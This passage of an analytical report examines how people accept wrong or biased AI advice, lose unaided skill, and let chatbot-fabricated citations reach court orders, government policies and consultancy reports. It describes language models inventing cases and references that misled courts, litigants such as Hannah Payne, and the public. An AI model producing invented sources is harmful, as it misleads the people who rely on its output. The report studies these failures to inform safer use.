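This calculation is weakest in assuming that the 28-point loss from a wrong recommendation stays the same however rare errors are. A physician who has just read 19 correct recommendations has less reason to check the next one than a physician who finds a mistake in every second recommendation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists a generally reliable system as one of the conditions under which users are least likely to catch an error. If the loss from each error doubled because errors were rarer, the overall loss at an error rate of 5% would be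 2.8 points instead of 1.4.

Physicians with correct advice scored 84.9%, and a score can't fall below zero, so a wrong recommendation can't lower it by more than 84.9 points. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the average loss can't exceed 4.2 points, well below the 14 points lost in the trial. A more accurate tool therefore reduces total harm even if physicians stop checking it. But the few patients who do get a wrong recommendation may be in more danger than before, because nobody is looking for the mistake.

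In laboratory studies, researchers choose which cases contain errors, whereas in practice a model's errors may cluster in difficult cases, where the reviewer is least able to catch them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

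Planting errors is nevertheless hard to avoid. The 22 physicians in the group with altered recommendations worked through 132 cases together. At a natural error rate of 5%, about seven of those cases would have contained a mistake, too few for a useful measurement. Planting errors gave the researchers 66 and let them compare right and wrong advice on the same case. But the patients were fictional and the decisions had no consequences, so people may take less care than they would at work. They may also take more, because they know somebody is watching. A single session also can't show whether people's judgement changes permanently, which experiments such as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* were designed to test.

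### What makes people more likely to accept a mistake

In both imaging experiments that compared beginners with experts, beginners accepted wrong advice more often. But years in a job are not enough to prevent the mistake. The pilots who shut down a working engine were professionals, and Goulas and colleagues found no clear difference between teachers with long and short careers. Experience probably helps when it lets a person easily see that the advice is wrong, as an expert can with a harmless bend in an artery.

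Teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology deferred more to the AI's harsh mark than to the colleague's. The university emphasizes this finding in its account of the study because schools tend to rely on such teachers to introduce AI. The paper presents it more cautiously because the uncertainty ranges for some of the groups overlap.

Beck and colleagues also found that participants with a more favourable view of AI and automation let more errors through. Some of the participants had answered a survey about their views a week before the emissions task, and their attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who had not taken the survey, more than half of the participants, performed much like the people who were keen on AI. An employer who recruits reviewers without asking about their views may well end up with the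 more trusting kind.

The effort of disagreeing also matters. Some participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object. The effect was small, but each participant checked only ten tables, and an employee who checks figures all day might feel the burden more.

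Time pressure probably also makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds multitasking and nearing the end of a shift as factors, and both may well apply to a night doctor in an emergency department.

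Evidence is mixed on whether a system's earlier accuracy affects how much people rely on it. Beck and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on a system that had performed well, and made more errors if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their own experiment, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, or people may have judged each figure separately. Nobody has yet run an experiment with months of correct advice before the first mistake, which is the one a hospital would most like to see.

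### Rejecting advice that is right

Reviewers can also fail by refusing good advice. Researchers call a general reluctance to rely on algorithms *algorithm aversion*, and it often sets in after people see an algorithm make a mistake. Beck and colleagues summarise earlier work in which this happened even though the algorithm outperformed humans overall.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how seeing an AI tool make errors affects what people will pay to use it. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it sensible to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

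| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who had seen more failures bid less. But from top to bottom, the value in the last column falls by 20 cents while the bids fall by only 6 cents, so people undervalued the best tool by far the most. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do it well. Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, but they found no significant difference.

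People sometimes reject correct advice because they lack the knowledge to recognise it. One of the correct figures in the emissions study came from a BlackBerry report, and accepting it required knowing about two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of the participants accepted it. A similar failure may explain the result of the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could consult it. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

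Accepting fewer wrong figures tends to mean rejecting more correct ones. In the emissions study, sceptical people did both, and were more accurate overall. That result depends on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures and rejects 15% of correct ones, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four in seven figures are wrong, as in the study, the sceptic handles 76% of figures correctly and the colleague 73%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic handles 84% correctly and the colleague about 89%. An employer who picked only sceptics because of the study could therefore make the office's results worse, unless missed errors do much more harm than needless corrections.

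### Benefits and errors in real clinics

Evidence from working clinics is more encouraging than the experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They tried to tell from the text alone which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between physicians with and without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong, since a few accepted errors would hardly change the notes as a whole.

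The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial. In their final analysis, which Sánchez reviews, Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted both the cancers that the readers found and those discovered before the next screening round. Readers supported by AI found 80.5% of these cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard two readers. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so false marks from the AI did not noticeably increase false alarms.

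The readers in Sweden may have been as suggestible as the 27 in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A trial of this kind measures the cancers that the AI helped readers find minus those it led them to overlook, and the first number can be much larger than the second if the AI is seldom wrong. This net result matters most to a health service deciding whether to use the system, but a woman whose cancer the AI missed may have a chance of detection closer to the 39% in the eye-tracking study.

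The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. With AI, readers found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number found between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have become apparent before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

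## Do people take on a model's biases, and do they keep them?

A doctor who follows one wrong recommendation makes one wrong decision, but if a model's errors are all biased in the same direction, her decisions may become biased that way too, and may stay biased after the hospital has switched the model off. Fixing the model is enough if she was only following its advice, but it won't correct her own judgement if she has learned the bias.

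### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely people follow biased advice in hiring, using 528 people in the United States and 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three men to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Their names and club memberships suggested that two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Each remaining interview list therefore had three of the four qualified candidates, and the researchers counted how often the majority were white.

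Participants first chose without AI and then saw three sets of recommendations, one balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations but based the moderate level of bias on the average preferences of three real language models. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants chose a white majority |
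|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With it, they reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured.

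The 90% figure is a little less alarming than it looks, because the severely biased AI recommended both white candidates, so anyone who accepted both recommendations ended up with a white majority. The four candidates were equally good, so following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie, and the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a better candidate. Participants also saw only one scenario at each level of bias, so they couldn't have spotted a pattern. But a recruiter with many similar CVs is in much the same position, and can make many defensible choices that add up to a heavily skewed list.

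Some participants said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them, but a severely biased AI could still sway their choices. Their choices shifted by only 4% on average when the AI followed the familiar stereotype, recommending white candidates for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones, but by 49% when it reversed the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar kind of bias was easier to notice.

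Some participants took an implicit association test before they read the CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test, which many employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%. This result is shaky, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons were. The figure also covers all the scenarios together, and there was no separate evidence that people who took the test first followed a biased AI less often. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

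The scenario without AI always came first, so the experiment can't show how participants would have chosen once the recommendations stopped.

### Judging alone afterwards

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what people carry over from an AI's advice in two phases. One group did a task with an AI's help and then continued without it, while a comparison group worked alone throughout. If the groups still differ in the second phase, the AI's earlier advice is the likely cause.

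Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Half learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and the other half learned the reverse. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples, 50 of them correctly. For the first group, the ten it got wrong all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and it labelled them all diseased. Participants then classified 25 new samples without any labels.

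*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 86 medical students. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | AI group, with labels | Comparison group, same phase | AI group, after the labels stopped | Comparison group, same phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people recruited online | 35% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
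| 197 people recruited online | 37% | 7% | 33% | 37% (now with AI) |
| 86 medical students | 35% | 1% | 26% | 1% |

People working alone found these samples easy. After the AI's labels were removed, people who had worked with them still made between half and nine-tenths as many errors as they had with the labels. In the experiment with 197 people, the groups swapped conditions halfway through. Those who first classified 40 samples alone still followed the AI when they later worked with it, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37%. About 81% of the participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

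Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on labels, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second fits the data better. Inattention should also cause errors on samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to the boundary. But the AI had labelled those correctly, and people got only 1% or 2% of them wrong after the labels stopped. The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Medical students who had worked with the AI put 76% of these in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 39% for students who had not. Those who had worked with the AI seem to have started diagnosing disease when fewer than half the cells were dark.

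Moving the boundary may have been sensible. The disease was invented, the instructions presented the AI as a system developed to help doctors, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right, so they could take the AI's labels as a hint about where the true boundary lay. On a real ward, a biopsy or a later diagnosis would sometimes reveal a doctor's mistake. The task also needed no medical knowledge, so we can't infer much from the result about how well medical training protects people from adopting a model's biases.

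The effect of correct advice also lasted. On the remaining samples with a right answer, the students who had worked with the AI made almost no errors in the second phase, compared with an error rate of 2% for the others. The gain is tiny, but an error rate of 2% left little room for a larger one.

### How a slight tilt grows

In the tissue experiments, the researchers put the bias into the AI, but Glickman and Sharot (2024) began with a small bias in people and let a network learn it. Their experiments, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, involved 1,401 participants in all.

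First, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias came mostly from the first quarter of the trials and shrank over time.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets of faces, again half sad and half happy. It labeled 65% of them "more sad". It was also slightly more accurate than the people whose answers it was trained on (66% compared with 63%), so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the network.

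To find out why the tilt had grown, Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on labels of varying quality. Tilt here means how many percentage points above 50% the share of "more sad" answers was.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Tilt in the labels | Tilt in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
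| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

Training adjusts a network so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. With accurate labels, the faces are a good guide to the right answer, and leaning towards "more sad" would only add mistakes. As the labels get noisier, the faces help less and the lean becomes more useful. With random labels, the faces don't help at all. Always answering "more sad" then matches 53% of the labels, whereas answering "more sad" 53% of the time matches only

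0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2%

A network that gave every set of faces a 53% chance of being more sad would be well calibrated. The large bias arises when the software has to choose one answer for each set. Many of the human judgements that institutions use as training labels are also noisy, so a slight bias in them could grow in the same way.

In the last step, 50 new people, working alone, judged 150 sets of faces and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged another 300 sets with the network. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs, which they did in about a third of disagreements. Even the answers they gave before seeing the network's shifted toward it. Overall, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last, most of the way to the network's own 65%.

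Glickman and Sharot also ran the whole chain with people in place of the network. A second group of people saw the first group's answers and then judged new sets of faces, calling 54.8% of them more sad. A third group, who worked with the second group's answers, showed no reliable change, at 51.5% compared with 50.6% beforehand.

The human partners were much less biased than the network, so there was less bias to learn from them. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, people's own "more sad" answers still rose to 55.3% in the last block. A colleague as consistently biased as the network could probably have a similar effect. The label also mattered, more than it did for the Greek teachers shown harsh marks. People changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with a human partner, but in 32% when they believed the same kind of human answers came from an AI.

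### Learning from an accurate model

The same process can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. After each estimate, they saw the answer of one of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made errors of the same average size in both directions.

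With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The biased algorithm shifted their estimates about 2 points to the right of those they gave before seeing any algorithm. The algorithm with random errors was just as inaccurate as the biased one but produced no such shift. In longer tests with separate groups of 50 people, accuracy improved by 3.6 points with the accurate algorithm, and estimates drifted by 5 points with the biased one, which is only a fifth of that algorithm's own bias.

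People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. An employer who relies on staff to report when a model has skewed their judgement might therefore receive no reports.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were shown six faces of different races and sexes and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man in 32% of trials before seeing such images and in 38% afterwards. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. The participants knew that they were looking at AI images of financial managers and then had to pick a financial manager, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.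 The experiment is still closer to everyday life than the one with dots, since people see AI images without asking for advice.

### Does the bias last outside the laboratory?

The experiments on faces, dots and tissue show that people can learn a model's bias within a single session. How long they keep it is unknown. In the face experiment, the network was still giving answers after every set, so the experiment didn't test whether the 61.4% would last without it. The tissue experiments removed the AI, but only for the rest of the session. Glickman and Sharot call for research on whether the effect lasts, and add that even a temporary effect could matter because so many people use AI.

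Most of the tasks were also unlike professional work. A radiologist has years of training and a reputation to protect, and sometimes finds out later that she was wrong. All three could make her harder to sway. But she may use the same model every day for years, and many of her cases are ambiguous, the kind in which the medical students leaned most towards the AI's earlier answers.

There is little direct evidence from working professionals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. A single case without a comparison group can't rule out other reasons for the change,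 but it suggests that professionals can pick up a model's criteria too.

### Loss of unaided skill

Someone who takes on a model's bias makes more errors in one direction. Relying on a model could also make people worse at the task in general, which researchers call *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

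*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

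A change in the patients may explain part of the drop in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the researchers had no record of why more than a third of the patients had come. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their rates in the three months beforehand had been unusually high by chance.

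Any growths the doctors missed were probably not the most dangerous kind. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, although they were too rare for a precise comparison.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was 2.9 points higher than on days without it but no higher than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues argue that trials comparing days with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the unaided group may already have lost some skill. This argument assumes that the doctors did lose skill, but a change in the patients could have lowered both detection rates instead.

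Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling in clinical medicine and found only the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

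| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Part of the gain seems to remain in the last column, but it disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each examination. The three who had found polyps least often before the AI arrived performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase, which raised the group's average. The trial found no evidence that the inexperienced doctors had learned anything lasting from the AI or lost skill by using it, but with so few examinations from three of the seven, a modest change could have gone undetected. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to about five points for the experienced doctors.

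The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people stop using the system. The results may also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI. If they largely ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

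A temporary loss would suggest a change in attention more than forgotten knowledge, and three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching for them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe only if hospitals ensure that doctors can still manage when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian trial, describe the Polish study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

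Doctors who train with AI from the start might never develop unaided skill in the first place. The little evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed past records of six doctors and linked early training with AI to better results in their later independent examinations. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. They caution that people usually get better at a procedure over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

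## What happens when an AI error is written into an official document, a medical record or a research paper?

A doctor who has picked up a model's bias can repeat it with every patient they see. A written error can spread further, to people who have never used the model and don't know that anyone else did.

Most of the proven cases involve *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model produces as fluently as true ones. Invented references are the easiest to prove, because a reader can look for the cited work and find that it doesn't exist. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* explains that a model writing a reference from memory predicts what a suitable one would look like, so it may combine a real journal and a real author with an article that nobody wrote.

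When a chatbot gives a reference, it appears below the user's question, often near a warning that the model makes mistakes. Once the reference is pasted into a report, readers see neither the question nor the warning. They see a footnote that looks like all the others, under the name of a ministry or a court, and they have some reason to trust it because such bodies are supposed to check what they publish. Anyone who then cites the report puts a second institution's name behind the claim. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as each person assumes that somebody earlier did the checking.

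A fake American court case went through several of these steps in 2023. Lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge exposed the fabrication and attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling with a do-not-cite watermark.

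UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases of American case law, imported the full text of the fake opinion, Varghese, along with the judge's ruling. They also added links from it to other fake cases it cited. Within days, both companies had replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer. The repair seems to have worked. By June 2026, other courts had cited the ruling more than 260 times, but only one had cited Varghese, as an example of a fake. However, this error was unusually easy to correct, because the case was famous and two companies could fix the copies that most lawyers would see.

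### From a prompt to a judge's order

Writing for the Supreme Court of Georgia in *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) describes how fake citations became part of a judge's decision. Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to draft the briefs opposing Payne's request and the order she proposed the judge should sign. She checked none of the citations the software produced.

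On 12 September 2025, the judge refused Payne a new trial in an order that the prosecutor had largely written. The order cited cases that don't exist and real cases that don't support the points they were cited for. It recorded who had prepared it, but not that software had supplied the citations. Payne appealed, and in December the prosecutor filed another brief with faulty citations and later withdrew nine of them.

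At the hearing on 18 March 2026, the justices asked her whether the citations had been in the draft she gave the judge. She said she didn't believe so and that her draft had been revised. The justices pointed out that the same cases were in her own briefs. Nine days later, she acknowledged in a sworn statement that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order.

More errors turned up as people looked harder. The justices first listed nine faulty citations from the order. The prosecutor then found twelve more in her briefs, and the justices found at least one that she had missed. Two of these extra citations were also in the judge's order, so the order had at least eleven faulty citations.

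In May 2026, the Supreme Court cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It also suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Nearly eight months after the original order, nobody had yet ruled on whether Payne's appeal had any merit. The new order may also go against Payne, since a court can reach the right result with bad citations. But the original order refused Payne for legal reasons that were partly fictional, and by signing it, the judge made one side's unchecked argument the decision that the next court had to start from.

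### Errors from judges' offices and prosecutors

In the Payne case, the justices could compare the order with the prosecutor's briefs. They would have had nothing to compare it with if the text had come from the judge's own staff. In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1252* identifies the tools as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and The Washington Post's *Federal judges using AI filed court orders with false quotes, fake names* (2025) describes the errors. Judges have less reason to be suspicious of a clerk's draft than of a lawyer's brief, which they expect to be one-sided and which an opposing lawyer can attack.

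Charlotin lists similar cases outside the United States. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. In India, a lawyer complained that all but two of the Supreme Court judgments cited in a Mumbai tribunal's insolvency order could not be verified. This was still an allegation in May, when the Supreme Court asked for a sworn list of the disputed citations.

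English prosecutors have cited non-existent cases to the High Court at least twice. The first time, in an extradition appeal, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) accepted that AI may have been the immediate source but told the judge that "the operative cause was human error", because nobody had verified the authorities (Legal Futures, *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*). That is a fair account of who was responsible, but it omits the tool's unreliability as a cause. Failing to check a citation is far more dangerous when it comes from a tool that sometimes makes cases up than when it is copied from a textbook, where the case usually exists.

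*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the CPS cited a fictitious case to the High Court for the second time. The court called the citation "unsatisfactory" but decided it had not affected the outcome. Fictitious citations probably often leave the outcome unchanged, since lawyers tend to cite several cases for a point, and the point may be correct even if one of the cases is invented.

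### What the court databases count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the largest of the lists described here. On 10 October 2026, it had 2,184 cases, including 1,492 American ones, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he describes as judgment calls, and he doesn't try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

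Vaquill AI found that 885 of the American entries concern people who represented themselves and 587 concern lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction. Many of the other lawyer entries are warnings or orders to explain.

The number of cases is still growing steadily, but the growth may no longer be accelerating. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day to his list in September 2025 and five or six a day by December. Between 17 May and 10 October 2026, his total rose from 1,455 to 2,184, or about five a day. Either the rate of new cases has levelled off or Charlotin has reached the limit of what he can find on his own.

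Other lists give different totals. In early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. At least 261 of Charlotin's cases therefore had no Westlaw warning. For the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026, counting both confirmed and suspected ones.

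It can be hard to say whether a case counts as an AI error when the court does not establish the source of the mistake. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a defence lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that do not exist. She admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain how they had got there, but stated that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and referred her for possible discipline. It did not determine where they had come from, and did not need to, because a lawyer must check her citations whatever tools she uses.

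A public tracker of AI incidents nevertheless listed the case, with generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the tracker's own rules exclude rulings that leave the origin of a false citation open. The entry even reported the lawyer's denial correctly. AI may have played a part despite her denial, but the fake citation doesn't prove it, because people also misremember case names and copy mistakes from old files. Someone who later uses the tracker to count AI errors will include this case, probably without reading the judgment.

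The same doubt applies, less strongly, to much of Charlotin's database. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, 321 list the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". AI is very likely the source of most of these, because cases with invented names and detailed invented quotations were rare before chatbots. But often the only evidence is how the citation looks.

### Government reports and policies

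Before publication, a government report may have no reader like the opposing side in a court case, which has a reason to check the citations. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Journalists at the news outlet News24 then checked its bibliography and found that at least six of the 67 references were fake. Editors at three journals confirmed that they had never published the cited articles.

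The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy about 17 days after publication. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he wrote that the "most plausible explanation" was that drafters had included AI-generated citations without proper verification, but he did not describe how the document was drafted. He also called the failure more than a technical issue because it had damaged the credibility of the whole draft. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he admitted his department had failed to spot the references before publication.

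Accounts of the affair differ slightly. Fasken dates the withdrawal to 26 April and The Next Web to 27 April. The Next Web also reports that the journals were real and only the articles were invented, while Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, cites News24 as finding that several of the journals were fictitious too. A reader who wants to settle these differences has to check the bibliography itself.

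The fake references may have had little influence on the policy's content. Fasken, a law firm, expects the new version to take much the same direction, because the draft was based on a government framework from 2024. If so, the drafters probably added at least some of the references to support positions the government already held. That would limit the damage to the policy, but it would also mean that readers were given evidence that played no part in the decision.

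Rest of World describes several earlier cases, including one at the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which admitted that two of its 2025 reports on digital threats cited sources invented by AI. Researchers at a German university had found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong. That is about 5%, compared with at least 9% of the references in the South African policy. A reader who checked five of that report's footnotes at random would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one.

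The consulting firm Deloitte was responsible for two others. In August 2025, the *Australian Financial Review* reported suspected AI use in a study that Deloitte had written for Australia's employment department. Academics alleged that the study contained made-up references and quotations. Deloitte confirmed in an email to the Department of Finance that generative AI had produced errors in the footnotes and reference list. It published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. In November 2025, a Canadian news outlet reported fake citations in a 526-page health care report that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected that report too.

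Correcting a citation doesn't necessarily correct the claim it was supposed to support. In a lawsuit that Vaquill AI summarises, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had deleted fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law in place, and it refused to accept this as a correction. Similarly, if consultants give a government a revised report with a real source for each sentence, someone still has to check whether each source supports its sentence, and whether the advice would have been different if the consultants had read the sources first.

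A US court looked at this kind of mismatch in August 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had required organisations receiving grants to prevent teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its funding notices supported this requirement with seven footnotes. Several local governments and non-profit organisations sued, and one of their lawyers checked each footnote. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) lists the results.

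| Footnotes | What the lawyer found |
|---|---|
| 2 | No such article exists |
| 3 | The authors are real and had written something with a similar title, but in a different journal |
| 2 | The plaintiffs did not challenge them |

The real articles behind the middle row did not support the department's claims either. HHS cited one, about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, to support a statement about how adolescents make decisions. A check that accepted any close match in a library catalogue would have passed all three.

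In his ruling of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was describing what they looked like and did not establish how the department had written the notices. Crosscheck argues that the fakes appeared where they did because the department needed research that may not have existed. By law, three-quarters of the programme's money must go to methods that rigorous studies have already shown to work, and HHS itself had acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. The argument is plausible, because a language model is more likely to invent a source when few real ones fit the request, but nobody has shown that this is what happened.

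A published document occasionally retains a trace of the AI software used in preparing it. Some web addresses in a May 2025 report on children's health by a Trump administration commission contained a tag that often indicates the use of ChatGPT. The White House described the report's errors as "formatting issues" and published a corrected version within hours. Cleaning up the links before publication would have removed the most direct evidence of where they came from.

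### AI-written notes in medical records

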